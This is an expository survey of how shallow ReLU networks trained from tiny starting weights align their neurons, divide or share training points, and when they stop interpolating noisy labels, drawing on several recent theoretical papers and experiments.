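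A neuron also becomes inactive on the points whose labels have the opposite sign to its output weight. Suppose the output weight is positive and the label $y_i$ is negative. While the network's output is still close to zero, the error at $x_i$ is negative, so the neuron's component along $x_i$ falls to zero and stays there. Town and colleagues prove that, if the starting weights are small enough, every neuron becomes inactive on all points of opposite sign during early alignment.

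A neuron can therefore only ever fit the points on which it starts active and whose labels have the same sign as its output weight. These points form its *initial set*, which is fixed before training; the neuron can later lose points from it but cannot gain any. After early alignment, each neuron fits only points whose labels match the sign of its output weight, so the neurons with positive output weights ("positive neurons") and those with negative ones ("negative neurons") train independently.

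### With enough neurons, one direction fits all the labels of a sign

Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, studied networks so wide that some positive neuron starts active on every positively labelled point, and some negative neuron on every negatively labelled point. Such a positive neuron turns towards

$$D_+=\frac1n\sum_{i:\,y_i>0}y_i\,x_i,\qquad \|D_+\|=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_{i:\,y_i>0}y_i^2}.$$

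A positive neuron that misses some of these points has a shorter sum, so it grows more slowly and is still negligible when the neurons active on every positive point become large. If several neurons cover all the positive points, they all point along $D_+$ and behave like one neuron. The sum $u$ of their squared norms approximately follows

$$\frac{du}{dt}=2\|D_+\|\Big(1-\frac{u}{n\|D_+\|}\Big)u ,$$

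the equation for a population that grows exponentially until it reaches a fixed capacity. Growth stops at $u=n\|D_+\|$, where the group fits every positive label. The slower positive neurons then stay small, like the slower neuron in the two-point example.

The same happens with the negative labels, usually at a different time. For a starting scale $\lambda$, the network fits the positive labels after a time of about $\log(1/\lambda)/\|D_+\|$ and the negative ones after about $\log(1/\lambda)/\|D_-\|$, where $D_-$ is the corresponding sum over the negative labels. Between these times, the loss hardly changes because the weights are near a *saddle point*, where the gradient is zero but some change to the weights would still lower the loss.

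Boursier and colleagues illustrated this with 60 neurons and two inputs, $(-0.5,1)$ with label $-1$ and $(2,1)$ with label $1$. The second coordinate acts as a bias, so we can plot the network as a function of one variable. After 4,000 steps, the neurons were still tiny but had gathered in two directions. By step 8,000, the positive group had fitted the point labelled $1$, and by step 15,000 the negative group had fitted the point labelled $-1$.

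The trained function has two kinks. The positive neurons point along $(2,1)$, so their output reaches zero exactly at the negative training point, and likewise the negative neurons' output reaches zero at the positive training point. The network learns this function even though a straight line also fits the two points, which contradicts an earlier conjecture that networks learn a linear function whenever one fits the data. The bent function can be represented with a smaller sum of squared weights than the line. Boursier and colleagues prove that, for orthonormal inputs and a wide enough network, training reaches the interpolating network with the smallest possible sum of squared weights as the starting weights shrink to zero.

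That proviso is demanding because, with 20 positive labels, a random neuron has a positive output weight and is active on all 20 points with probability $2^{-21}$, about one in two million. The width needed therefore grows exponentially with the number of examples. Boursier and colleagues expected narrower networks to also fit the data, but with more kinks, more saddle points during training and a larger norm.

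### Computing the assignment in advance

Town and colleagues give a procedure that predicts which neurons in a network of any width become large, when they do so, and which points they fit. They prove that as the initialisation scale $\alpha$ tends to zero, training follows the prediction except at the instants when a neuron jumps to its final size. The theorem assumes orthonormal inputs, balanced neurons with random directions, at least one suitable neuron for every point, and no ties.

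The procedure measures each neuron's size by an exponent $\ell_j$, defined by $\|w_j\|=\alpha^{-\ell_j}$. An exponent of $-1$ means the neuron still has its starting norm $\alpha$, and an exponent of 0 means its norm is of order 1. If we measure time in units of $\log(1/\alpha)$, then when a neuron's norm grows exponentially at rate $\|D_j\|$, its exponent rises linearly at the same rate. The procedure runs as follows.

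1. Find each neuron's initial set. Set every exponent to $-1$ and mark every neuron and every point as unfitted.
2. For each unfitted neuron, compute $D_j=\frac1n\sum y_i x_i$ over the unfitted points in its set. Its length is $\frac1n\sqrt{\sum y_i^2}$, because the inputs are orthonormal.
3. Compute how long each unfitted neuron needs to reach exponent 0, which is $-\ell_j/\|D_j\|$. The neuron with the shortest time is the next to become large.
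4. Give that neuron its final weights, $w_j=s_j\,nD_j/\sqrt{\|nD_j\|}$ and $a_j=s_j\sqrt{\|nD_j\|}$, where $s_j$ is the sign of its output weight. Then $a_jw_j=nD_j$, so the neuron produces exactly $y_i$ at each unfitted point in its set.
5. Raise the exponent of every other unfitted neuron by its own $\|D_j\|$ times the time that has passed. Mark the large neuron and its points as fitted, and return to step 2 until no unfitted neuron has an unfitted point in its set.

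In the limit, a neuron that has become large never changes again, because no error remains on any point where it is active. The other neurons still change direction. Suppose a small neuron has two points in its set and a larger neuron has just fitted one of them. The error at that point is now zero, so the small neuron's component along it stops growing, while its component along the unfitted point keeps growing exponentially. The small neuron soon aligns almost entirely with the unfitted point.

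### A worked case with four points

In an example with four orthonormal inputs, labels $y=(3,4,1,2)$ and three positive neurons, neuron A has the initial set {1, 2}, B has {2, 3} and C has {3, 4}. The initial growth rates are $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}/4=1.25$ for A, $\sqrt{4^2+1^2}/4=1.03$ for B and $\sqrt{1^2+2^2}/4=0.56$ for C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial set | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Growth rate from time 0 | 1.25 | 1.03 | 0.56 |
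| Exponent at time 0.80 | 0 (fits 1 and 2) | −0.18 | −0.55 |
| Growth rate from time 0.80 | – | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Exponent at time 1.50 | – | 0 (fits 3) | −0.16 |
| Growth rate from time 1.50 | – | – | 0.50 |
| Exponent at time 1.82 | – | – | 0 (fits 4) |

Neuron A reaches exponent 0 at time $1/1.25=0.80$ and then fits points 1 and 2. By then, B has covered 82% of the distance to exponent 0. B then loses point 2, and its growth rate drops from 1.03 to 0.25 because only point 3, with label 1, is left in its set. C now grows more than twice as fast as B, but B is much closer to exponent 0. B becomes large at time 1.50 and fits point 3, which leaves C with only point 4.

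B ends up fitting only point 3, although most of its growth came from point 2. Point 3 contributed very little to B's early growth: without it, B would have started growing at a rate of 1.00 instead of 1.03. B and C could each have fitted both points in their sets, but each ended up with one because other neurons had already fitted the rest.

Small changes to the example show how much the outcome for one neuron depends on everything else:

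- Without neuron B, C would fit points 3 and 4 together at time 1.79.
- Without training point 1, B would start faster than A and fit points 2 and 3. A would have no unfitted points left and would stay small forever.
- With a fourth neuron active on all four points, that neuron would grow at a rate of $\sqrt{30}/4=1.37$, become large at time 0.73 and fit everything.

Dividing points among neurons also increases the norm of the weights. A neuron that fits a set of points adds $\sqrt{\sum y_i^2}$, with the sum taken over those points, to half the squared norm of all the weights. Here, the total is $5+1+2=8$, while a single neuron fitting all four points would give only $\sqrt{30}\approx 5.48$. The network without B would have a total of $5+\sqrt5\approx 7.24$, so in this case the extra neuron increases the total.

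After training, B is still active on point 2. Its component along $x_2$ stopped growing when A fitted the point, but it never became negative. Listing the points on which a neuron is active can therefore overstate what the neuron fits. B's component along $x_2$ vanishes only in the limit as $\alpha$ tends to zero, and it shrinks slowly. With $\alpha=10^{-6}$, it would be roughly 0.09, compared with 1 along $x_3$.

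### Six neurons and 64 points

To see the predicted steps clearly, Town and colleagues trained six neurons from a starting norm of $e^{-500}$. This is far too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, so they stored rescaled weights and tracked the logarithm of the scale separately. The data were 64 orthonormal inputs in 64 dimensions, with the absolute values of Gaussian random numbers as labels. Because all the labels were positive, the loss curve showed one sequence of steps instead of two mixed together.

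The loss stayed flat for long stretches, separated by abrupt drops at the times the procedure had predicted. At each drop, one neuron grew to its final norm and the network fitted another group of points. On a logarithmic scale, each neuron's norm rose in straight segments, and the slope decreased whenever some of that neuron's points were fitted by another neuron. The small neurons also changed direction quickly after the first drop, as predicted.

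The first drop came at about epoch 507,000, which agrees with a rough estimate. A typical neuron starts active on half of the 64 points, where the labels have a mean square of 1, so its growth rate is about $\sqrt{32}/64\approx0.088$. Growing from $e^{-500}$ to a norm of about 1 takes $500/0.088$ units of time, or about 570,000 steps of size 0.01. The fastest of six neurons should take somewhat fewer steps.

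This run was designed to be close to the theory's limit, so it is better evidence for the mathematics than for how ordinary networks behave. At conventional starting scales, the waiting times are short and the jumps would overlap.

### Why about log n neurons are enough

When the inputs are orthonormal, two neurons can fit any labels, one fitting the positive labels and the other the negative ones. Gradient descent needs more than two only because the neurons start in random directions and can't pick up new training points during training.

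A given point is in a random neuron's initial set with probability 1/4, because the neuron must be active on the point and have the right output sign. All $m$ neurons miss the point with probability $(3/4)^m$, so the chance that they all miss at least one of $n$ points is at most $n(3/4)^m$. This chance is below 1% with 41 neurons for 1,000 points and with 65 neurons for a million. Training can never fit a point that all the neurons miss, but if every point is in some neuron's initial set, the procedure ends with every label fitted.

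Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025) prove in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* that the width needed for every point to have a suitable neuron grows as $\log n$. For this to hold with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, $4\log(n/\varepsilon)$ neurons are enough and at least about $3\log(n/\varepsilon)$ are necessary.

The same randomness determines how the points are divided among the neurons. A neuron starts active on about half of the points whose labels match its sign. The first neuron of that sign to become large therefore fits about half of them, the next fits about half of the remainder, and so on. With 64 positive labels, the numbers would be roughly 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The last neurons fit only one or two points, by the same rule as the neuron that fits 32.

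The halving is only approximate, partly because neurons with large initial sets tend to become large early. Town and colleagues address this by proving that, with high probability, the halving holds for every possible order of the neurons at once. They track the halving until at most about $2\sqrt n$ points are left, then assume the worst case, in which each remaining point gets its own neuron.

Even that worst case adds little to the norm. Suppose all $n$ labels equal 1. Half the squared norm is $\sqrt n$ if one neuron fits every point, and $n$ if each point has its own neuron. With repeated halving, it is $\sqrt{n/2}+\sqrt{n/4}+\dots\approx 2.4\sqrt n$. For 10,000 points, these values are 100, 10,000 and about 241. The general theorem bounds half the squared norm by $5(\sqrt{n_+}+\sqrt{n_-})$ times the largest absolute value of the labels, where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive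 and negative labels. So even a narrow network ends up with a norm much closer to that of the lowest-norm solution than to that of a network with a separate neuron for every point.

The bound doesn't determine how the norm changes with the width. In experiments with 32 points, Town and colleagues found that the norm approached the minimum as they added neurons, provided training started from tiny weights. We would expect this from the theory, because wider networks are more likely to contain a neuron that starts active on nearly all the points of one sign. But when they used the default starting weights of PyTorch, a standard software library, the norm kept rising with the width.

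### Inputs that are only nearly at right angles

Real inputs are rarely exactly orthogonal. If two inputs overlap slightly, an error at one changes a neuron's component along the other, and the neuron can stop activating on a point it should have fitted. Dana and colleagues show that training still fits every label if the overlaps are small enough. With $4\log(n/\varepsilon)$ neurons, the loss tends to zero with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, at an exponential rate of order at least $1/n$.

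The proof shows that each point always has at least one neuron active on it whose sign matches the point's label. For a point with a positive label, the relevant neuron is the positive one with the largest component along the point. If the network's output at the point is zero or negative, the error there is at least as large as the label, so the point raises this component more strongly than all the other points together can lower it. If the output is positive, some positive neuron must be active on the point, since negative neurons can only lower the output. As long as every point has such a neuron, the loss continues to fall.

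The first case requires the overlaps to be small in total. Dana and colleagues measure them by the largest factor by which the matrix of dot products between different inputs can stretch a vector. For $n$ training examples, this factor must be below about $1/\sqrt n$, or lower still if the labels differ greatly in size. For random inputs of length about 1 with $d$ entries each, it is around $\sqrt{n/d}$, so $d$ must exceed roughly $n^2$. A hundred random examples would therefore need about 10,000 entries each, up to a constant factor.

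Unlike the step-by-step procedure, the theorem holds for any starting scale. It requires every output weight to start at least as large as the norm of the input weights, so that the output weight can't change sign. Dana and colleagues give an example where training fails without this condition. The theorem guarantees that the network fits every point but, unlike the procedure, doesn't establish which neurons fit which points.

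The requirement that $d$ exceed $n^2$ is probably much stricter than necessary. Dana and colleagues trained 500 networks on random data in 100 dimensions, with a number of neurons proportional to $\log n$. Training was very likely to reach zero loss with up to about 2,900 examples, and almost never did with more than about 3,100. When they varied the dimension, the threshold grew in proportion to $d$. With 2,900 inputs in 100 dimensions, most inputs can't be nearly orthogonal to all the others, so fitting the data doesn't depend on the conditions that make the assignment predictable.

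Boursier and colleagues trained 200 neurons on 75 nearly orthogonal Gaussian inputs in 150 dimensions, with labels generated by a fixed network of six neurons. The neurons first gathered in two main directions, and one cluster grew before the other, much as the theory for very wide networks predicts. Late in training, however, the neurons moved slightly away from these directions, and two directions accounted for only about 80% of the variation in the final weights.

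With only two hundred neurons, it is very unlikely that any would start active on all the points of one sign. If the inputs had been exactly orthogonal, several neurons would have had to divide the points among themselves. A likely reason for the two clusters is that many small overlaps between inputs add up and let neurons become active on points where they started inactive. The labels also followed a pattern in the inputs, which may have helped, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

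### Two points with opposite labels

The results so far use the squared loss. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) analysed a two-neuron classifier trained with the exponential loss, which, like the logistic loss, never reaches zero. The neurons have biases, and their output weights are fixed at $+1$ and $-1$. The two training points lie on a line, at $-1$ with label $-1$ and at $+1$ with label $+1$. Writing the bias as an extra coordinate turns these inputs into $(-1,1)$ and $(1,1)$, which are at right angles.

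Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that once the loss is below 0.5, which guarantees that the network classifies both points correctly, the positive neuron ends up active only on the point at $+1$ and the negative neuron only on the point at $-1$. After that, neither neuron becomes active on the other point again. This holds for gradient descent with finite step sizes and doesn't require tiny starting weights.

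Although the assignment is settled early, the boundary between the classes takes extremely long to reach its best position, halfway between the points. After specialisation, the boundary is at

$$x^*=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2},$$

where $w_1,b_1$ belong to the positive neuron and $w_2,b_2$ to the negative one. Each neuron now learns only from its own point. The faster one slows down as its point becomes well classified, and the two eventually grow at nearly the same rate. By then, $b_2-b_1$ has settled near a constant that depends on the initial weights. The denominator grows only like the logarithm of the number of steps $t$, so $x^*$ approaches 0 like $1/\ln t$. To halve the remaining distance, training has to run for about the square of the number of steps so far.

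In 10,000 runs with a common random initialisation, the loss fell below 0.5 in 2,368. These were the runs in which both neurons initially pointed in the right direction, which happens about a quarter of the time. In about 10% of the successful runs, the constant in the numerator was at least 1. To bring the boundary within 0.01 of the middle in those runs, the denominator must reach about 100, which takes on the order of $e^{100}$ steps. The random starting weights therefore affect the boundary for any practical length of training, even though both neurons fit their points early on.

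### What right angles leave out

When all inputs are orthogonal, the network cannot learn a general pattern. Training only adds multiples of the training inputs to $w_j$, so $w_j\cdot x$ keeps its initial value for any new input $x$ orthogonal to all of them. If that value is tiny, the network's output is close to zero, whatever the correct label is. The same applies to a point left out of the training set, because the remaining points carry no information about its label. Every fitted label in this theory is therefore memorised in the leave-one-out sense.

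This includes the labels fitted by a neuron that covers 32 points. Those points have nothing in common except the sign of their labels and that they were on the active side of a random direction at the start. The number of examples a neuron fits is therefore a poor guide to whether it has learned a rule, because a neuron that fits many points may be storing them all with fewer parameters than separate neurons would need.

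Assuming that all inputs are at right angles to each other also makes large datasets look harder to fit than they probably are. The network has to fit each point from that point's error alone, and Dana and colleagues show that the final rate of convergence is then at most of order $1/\sqrt n$, so training slows down as examples are added. They regard this slowdown as an artefact of the assumption, since interaction between related inputs should speed up learning. Most image datasets couldn't satisfy the assumption anyway. For example, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 have only about 3,000 numbers each, so they can't all be at right angles.

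Neurons' turning and growing are usually less separate in training than in the theory. When Boursier and colleagues trained a network on five points that weren't orthogonal, groups of neurons changed direction as they grew. When points aren't orthogonal, fitting one also changes a neuron's components along the others, so the neuron can become active on points outside its initial set.

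## When neurons gather on a few shared directions instead

Orthogonal inputs lead neurons to divide the training points among themselves because each neuron has many directions in which it can settle. Suppose all $n$ labels are positive. A positive neuron that is active on some subset of the points turns towards the label-weighted sum of that subset. A neuron pointing in that direction is active on exactly the same subset, so it stays there. Every non-empty subset therefore has its own extremal vector, a direction at which a neuron can settle during early alignment. There are $2^n-1$ such vectors, which is more than a million for 20 points.

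Now suppose every pair of inputs overlaps slightly, so that $x_i\cdot x_k>0$. The sum over any subset then has a positive dot product with every training point, so a positive neuron becomes active on more and more points, as in the two-point example, until it is active on all of them. The only extremal vector left is the sum over all $n$ points. This takes longer when the overlaps are smaller, so the starting weights must be small enough for the neurons to finish turning before the errors change.

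Real inputs overlap in more complicated ways. Researchers have worked out several special cases, where the number of directions the neurons gather on depends on the number of classes, rules or clusters in the data and not on the number of examples.

### Two well-separated classes

In *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*, Min, Mallada and Vidal (2024) studied two-class data in which any two inputs have a positive dot product if they share a label and a negative one if they don't. They trained a classifier with the logistic or exponential loss, starting from small, balanced weights.

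The vector $D_j$ is a sum of active points, each multiplied by its label and a positive number, so under this assumption it has a positive dot product with every positive point and a negative one with every negative point. A positive neuron's active set can therefore only gain positive points and lose negative ones, and each point switches at most once. The neuron ends up active on all the positive points and none of the negative ones, or inactive on all the data.

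Min and colleagues also bound the time this takes. Let $\mu$ be the smallest value of $y_iy_k\cos(x_i,x_k)$ over all pairs, which measures how well the classes are separated. A neuron that is active on $k$ points waits at most about $1/(k\sqrt\mu)$ for its next switch, and adding up these waits gives a total of order $\log n/\sqrt\mu$. (They sum the loss over the examples instead of averaging it, which makes time run $n$ times faster.)

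A positive neuron needs to start active on only one positive point to end up active on all of them. A neuron with a random initial direction is active on at least one positive point with probability at least one half, so with ten positive neurons, the chance that none of them starts this way is below one in a thousand. If the inputs were orthogonal, a positive neuron would have to start active on every positive point to end up active on all of them.

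These neurons fit the labels without memorising them in the leave-one-out sense. Suppose we remove one positive point $x$ from the training set. Every update to a positive neuron still adds positive points or subtracts negative ones, and both raise $w_j\cdot x$. Every update to a negative neuron lowers $w_j\cdot x$. Once the weights have grown well beyond their starting size, the network classifies $x$ correctly without having trained on it. With orthogonal inputs, updates from the remaining points leave $w_j\cdot x$ unchanged.

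Min and colleagues tested their theory on handwritten zeros and ones. They subtracted the average image from every input, which made most pairs of images satisfy the assumption, and trained 50 neurons from weights of size $10^{-6}$. The neurons lined up with the sums of the two classes after about 2,000 steps, and the loss began to fall after about 3,000. The average weights of the two groups of neurons looked like the average digits when displayed as images. The alignment weakened once the loss started to fall. Min and colleagues suspect that the neurons then had to fit some images that violated the assumption, for which the class average isn't the best direction.

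### Labels produced by one neuron

In a regression problem, the neurons may have to turn again after they have gathered. In *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network*, Chistikov, Englert and Lazić (2023) generated the labels with a single "teacher" neuron, $y_i=\max(0,v^*\cdot x_i)$, and assumed that every input lies within 45° of $v^*$, so all the labels are positive and all pairs of inputs overlap. As in the argument above, every positive neuron that starts active on at least one point becomes active on all of them, and these neurons all align with the label-weighted sum of the inputs. The negative neurons become inactive on the points one by one and then stop moving.

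The label-weighted sum generally doesn't point along $v^*$, so the bundle of positive neurons has to turn while it grows. The hardest part of the proof is showing that the bundle doesn't split on the way. Chistikov and colleagues define a region around the path and prove that the bundle can't leave it and that the angles between the neurons don't increase inside it. The training loss then converges to zero. However many neurons the trained network has, it tends to one that computes exactly the teacher's function as the starting weights shrink to zero. Extra neurons matter only because they make it more likely that at least one positive neuron starts active on some point.

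This outcome also shows that gradient descent can find a network with the fewest directions without minimising the norm. With orthogonal inputs and a wide enough network, training reached the interpolating network with the smallest norm, which also had the fewest directions. But Chistikov and colleagues show that, for some training sets labelled by one neuron, a network with two directions fits the data with a smaller norm than any network with one. Training from tiny weights still ends with one direction on these sets.

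They also trained networks of 200 neurons by ordinary gradient descent on data in 4 to 1,024 dimensions. The angles between the data and the teacher were spread around 45°, so the data often broke the assumption. The largest angle between active neurons at the end of training fell as the starting scale fell. The theorem needs a starting scale exponentially small in the number of examples, which nobody would use in practice.

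### Neurons that specialise to clusters

One shared direction isn't enough when different parts of the data follow different rules. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) generated inputs in clusters. Each cluster $c$ has a mean $\mu_c$ and its own predictive direction $v_c$, and an input's label is a non-linear function of $v_c\cdot x$ plus a little noise. The training data don't identify the clusters, so to predict well the network has to recognise which cluster an input belongs to and apply that cluster's rule.

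They trained two-layer networks of 4,096 neurons and measured how close each neuron's weights lay to the plane spanned by $\mu_c$ and $v_c$ for the best-matching cluster. A neuron counted as specialised if the cosine was at least 0.9. With 25 clusters in 60 dimensions, about 3,900 ReLU neurons mattered to the output, and 15.7% of these were specialised. On average, a specialised neuron's own cluster supplied 65% of its squared activation, compared with 4% if it had responded equally to all clusters. In a second dataset with 50 clusters in 40 dimensions, 22.2% of the neurons that mattered were specialised, and their own clusters supplied 97% of their squared activation. When they randomised the weight directions, almost no neurons reached the threshold.

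The specialised neurons can't simply be copies of individual examples. In the 25-cluster data, most of an input's length comes from coordinates irrelevant to its label, so weights pointing along a single training input would typically have a cosine below 0.5. But in both datasets, more than three quarters of the ReLU neurons that mattered weren't specialised, and Abedsoltan and colleagues didn't test whether any of those fitted individual points. With GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, only about 430 neurons mattered in the 25-cluster data and 78% of them were specialised, but they responded less exclusively to their own clusters.

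Sharing neurons within clusters also made learning more efficient. With one or two clusters, a method that learns one set of relevant directions for the whole input space did about as well as the networks. As the number of clusters grew, that method lost most of its advantage over a method that learns no directions, while the networks stayed ahead of both. With enough data, the networks even beat separate predictors that had the true cluster identities but learned no directions.

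Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that neurons specialise in a simplified version of the problem with $K$ clusters, small starting weights and a cubic rule in each cluster. Early in training, every neuron aligns with the plane of one cluster, and is equally likely to align with any of them. About $K\log(K/\eta)$ neurons are therefore enough to cover all the clusters with probability $1-\eta$. For example, 25 clusters need about 196 neurons to keep the risk of missing one to 1%. The number of neurons needed doesn't depend on the number of training points, whereas in the orthogonal theory it grew with the logarithm of that number.

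### More examples leave fewer places to settle

The cluster theorem assumes unlimited data, so there are no individual training points for a neuron to fit. In *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2025) work out how many training examples it takes for neurons to behave, during early alignment, almost as they would with unlimited data.

The vector $D(w,0)$, which turns a neuron during early alignment, is an average over the training set. With unlimited data, it would be the expected value

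$$\bar D(w)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,x\;\text{if } w\cdot x>0,\ \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise}\,\big].$$

Boursier and Flammarion prove that the finite average differs from $\bar D(w)$ by at most about $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$ times the typical length of $y\,x$, for all directions $w$ at once. Random label errors are part of the same average, so they mostly cancel out. So once $n$ exceeds a multiple of $d\log d$, every extremal vector of the training set is very likely to lie close to an extremal vector of the true distribution. The multiple depends on the distribution and on how close the vectors must be.

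This doesn't prove that there are few extremal vectors, since many could crowd around the same limit, or the true distribution could have many of its own. For linear labels, however, the limit is easy to work out. Suppose $y=\beta^*\cdot x$ plus noise, and that $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely. Reversing the sign of $x$ leaves $(\beta^*\cdot x)\,x$ unchanged, and every half-space contains one of $x$ and $-x$. So whatever direction a neuron starts in, it sees half of the total:

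$$\bar D(w)=\tfrac12\,\Sigma\beta^*,\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb{E}[xx^\top].$$

All the positive neurons turn towards $\Sigma\beta^*$ and all the negative ones turn towards $-\Sigma\beta^*$, so there are two directions, compared with exponentially many in the orthogonal case. Boursier and Flammarion conjecture that the number of directions is also small whenever a small network produced the labels.

### The sample size at which interpolation stops

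If the neurons point in only two directions, the network may be unable to fit noisy labels, however many neurons it has. Boursier and Flammarion prove that this happens for linear labels with noise when $n$ is at least of order $d^3\log d$. If the starting scale is below a threshold of order $1/d$, gradient flow converges with high probability to the function

$$h(x)=\max(0,\beta_+\cdot x)-\max(0,-\beta_-\cdot x).$$

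Here $\beta_+$ is the ordinary least-squares solution on the training points with $\beta^*\cdot x\ge 0$, and $\beta_-$ is the solution on the rest. Both are close to $\beta^*$, so the network is nearly linear. It doesn't interpolate, but its excess test error is of order $d/n$ and vanishes as the training set grows.

Boursier and Flammarion's proof has three stages. In the first, early alignment makes every positive neuron active on exactly the points with $\beta^*\cdot x\ge0$ and every negative neuron active on exactly the others. The two groups then train separately, each acting like a single linear neuron on its own half of the data. In the second stage, each group grows until it is close to the least-squares solution for its half. In the third, the weights stay near this point and converge.

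Training stops there even though nearly every example still has an error. At a least-squares solution, the errors satisfy $\sum_i (y_i-h(x_i))\,x_i=0$, where the sum is over the half of the data that the group fits. This sum equals $nD_j$ for every neuron in the group, so none of them moves. A neuron active on a different set of points would generally have a non-zero $D_j$ and could start to fit the noise, but no such neuron remains.

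The theorem needs some artificial assumptions. The inputs must be symmetric, with a covariance close to the identity, and each output weight must start at least twice as large as the norm of its input weights. The most restrictive condition is that no input may lie near the boundary $\beta^*\cdot x=0$, so $|\beta^*\cdot x|$ must always exceed $c\|x\|/\sqrt d$ for some constant $c$. This gap ensures that a neuron pointing only roughly in the right direction still has the right active set. A rough calculation shows where $d^3$ comes from. Inputs have length about $\sqrt d$, so the error in the neurons' directions is of order $\sqrt{d^2\log n/n}$. To make this smaller than a gap of order $1/\sqrt d$, $n$ must be of order $d^3\log d$.

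Boursier and Flammarion dropped the gap and the special starting weights in their experiments. They trained 10,000 neurons on five-dimensional Gaussian inputs with noisy linear labels, using eight million steps of stochastic gradient descent for each training set. Although the network had 60,000 weights, it stopped interpolating at about 3,000 examples. With fewer examples, it fitted the noise and had a much larger test error than least squares, as in tempered overfitting. Its test error was close to the noise level once the training set was larger than this.

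The neurons aligned more closely with the least-squares solution when there were more examples. With 500 examples, 69% of the neurons had an absolute cosine similarity below 0.9 with that solution. With 5,000, 91% were above 0.9. These percentages count every neuron equally, whatever its norm, so they don't measure how much each group contributed to the output.

The few stray neurons above the threshold are the closest thing in this experiment to neurons that memorise. They hadn't aligned by the end of the early phase, and they later grew and fitted a few data points. Their effect was small. With 8,000 examples, the training loss ended at about 0.082, just below the noise variance of 0.09, and the test error was slightly worse than with least squares. So even in a network that has mostly learned the rule, a few neurons can fit individual examples.

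The threshold's dependence on the dimension is less clear. In ten dimensions, interpolation stopped at about 10,000 examples, but the network came close to least squares only at about 80,000. Boursier and Flammarion consider the first figure roughly consistent with $d^3$. Doubling the dimension from five to ten multiplies $d^3$ by 8, but the number of examples at which interpolation stopped grew by a factor of about 3.3. The number needed to come close to least squares grew by a factor of at least 16, since the five-dimensional network was already close at 5,000. Two values of the dimension are too few to establish a power law.

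The threshold is consistent with the networks that fitted 50,000 random labels on CIFAR-10. Each image had 2,352 numbers, and $2{,}352^3$ is about 13 billion, so the training set was far too small for this theory to predict a failure. The task was also classification, where Boursier and Flammarion note that interpolation is usually easier than in regression.

Other versions of the experiment gave similar results. Networks also stopped interpolating above some sample size when a five-neuron network produced the labels. With GELU neurons, a network of 10,000 neurons already failed to interpolate 500 examples, whether trained with stochastic gradient descent or Adam. This is surprising, since theory predicts that infinitely wide networks with smooth neurons do interpolate. Boursier and Flammarion suggest that GELU makes noise harder to fit because it is almost linear near zero, where training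 starts.

### When the missing directions were needed

In the linear example, the only thing the network fails to fit is noise, so the failure improves its predictions. The same mechanism can prevent a network from fitting a real pattern. In their earlier paper on early alignment, Boursier and Flammarion give a counterexample with three points. One dataset that meets their conditions has inputs $-0.9$, $0$ and $0.9$, with a constant 1 appended to each as a bias, and labels $1$, $0.1$ and $1$. Two neurons can fit this V shape exactly.

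All three inputs overlap and all three labels are positive, so there is a single extremal vector. Every positive neuron that starts active on any of the points becomes active on all of them, and together these neurons act as one linear function. The best linear fit is the constant 0.7, which leaves errors of $0.3$, $-0.6$ and $0.3$. Then

$$D_j=\tfrac13\big[0.3\,(-0.9,1)-0.6\,(0,1)+0.3\,(0.9,1)\big]=(0,0),$$

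so the positive neurons stop. A positive neuron active only on the third point would have $D_j=(0.09,0.1)$ and would grow, but early alignment has left no such neuron. Negative neurons can't help either, because in this dataset adding one to the linear fit only increases the loss.

Boursier and Flammarion prove that the network converges to this linear fit at any width if the starting scale is below a threshold that doesn't depend on the width. Well-known theorems guarantee that infinitely wide networks reach zero loss, but those theorems assume either smooth neurons or infinite data. Either assumption ensures that neurons keep covering all directions during training.

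The counterexample applies to a range of similar datasets, but only if the output weights start at least as large as the norms of the input weights. Otherwise some output weights change sign early on, neurons continue to cover all the necessary directions, and the network fits all three points. Boursier and Flammarion also report a larger example in which the network fails even without this condition, ending up equivalent to five neurons when the data needed eight. They leave open whether the same failure can happen in classification.

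The three-point dataset doesn't show whether the label 0.1 is an error or a real feature of the data. The constant 0.7 may be a sensible prediction if the label is an error, but the network has missed the pattern if the label is real. Early alignment produces the same fit in both cases, so a failure to interpolate isn't evidence that a network has found the right rule.

### The rival explanation from step size

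Large gradient steps might also keep an overparameterised network from interpolating, independently of early alignment. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature $\kappa$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta\kappa$. The distance shrinks only if $\kappa<2/\eta$, so gradient descent with large steps can't settle at a sharply curved minimum.

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* that interpolating noise requires a sharp minimum when the inputs are one-dimensional. Suppose the labels of $n$ evenly spaced inputs are pure noise of size $\sigma$. Neighbouring inputs are about $1/n$ apart, so a function through all the labels has slopes of order $\sigma n$. The slope changes by a similar amount at the majority of the points, so the changes add up to order $\sigma n^2$. Qiao and colleagues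 prove that the curvature of the loss must be at least of this order too, however many neurons the network has. Gradient descent can therefore settle at an interpolating solution only if its step size is no larger than order $1/n^2$.

This can't explain the failure in Boursier and Flammarion's theorems, which are for gradient flow, where the steps are infinitely small. Qiao and colleagues don't assume small starting weights, so their result doesn't depend on early alignment. Both mechanisms could operate in the same training run.

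Boursier and Flammarion tried to distinguish these explanations experimentally. They took the network trained on 8,000 examples and continued training for four million steps while reducing the step size from 0.01 to about $10^{-8}$. If large steps had been preventing interpolation, the loss should have been able to fall towards zero. It fell only from about 0.082 to just above 0.0815. This favours their explanation, but the step sizes in the continued run add up to only about 4% of the original total, so the run can't rule out very slow progress towards interpolation. In a separate run from scratch with steps of 0.001, the network again ended near the least-squares solution, which makes slow progress less likely.

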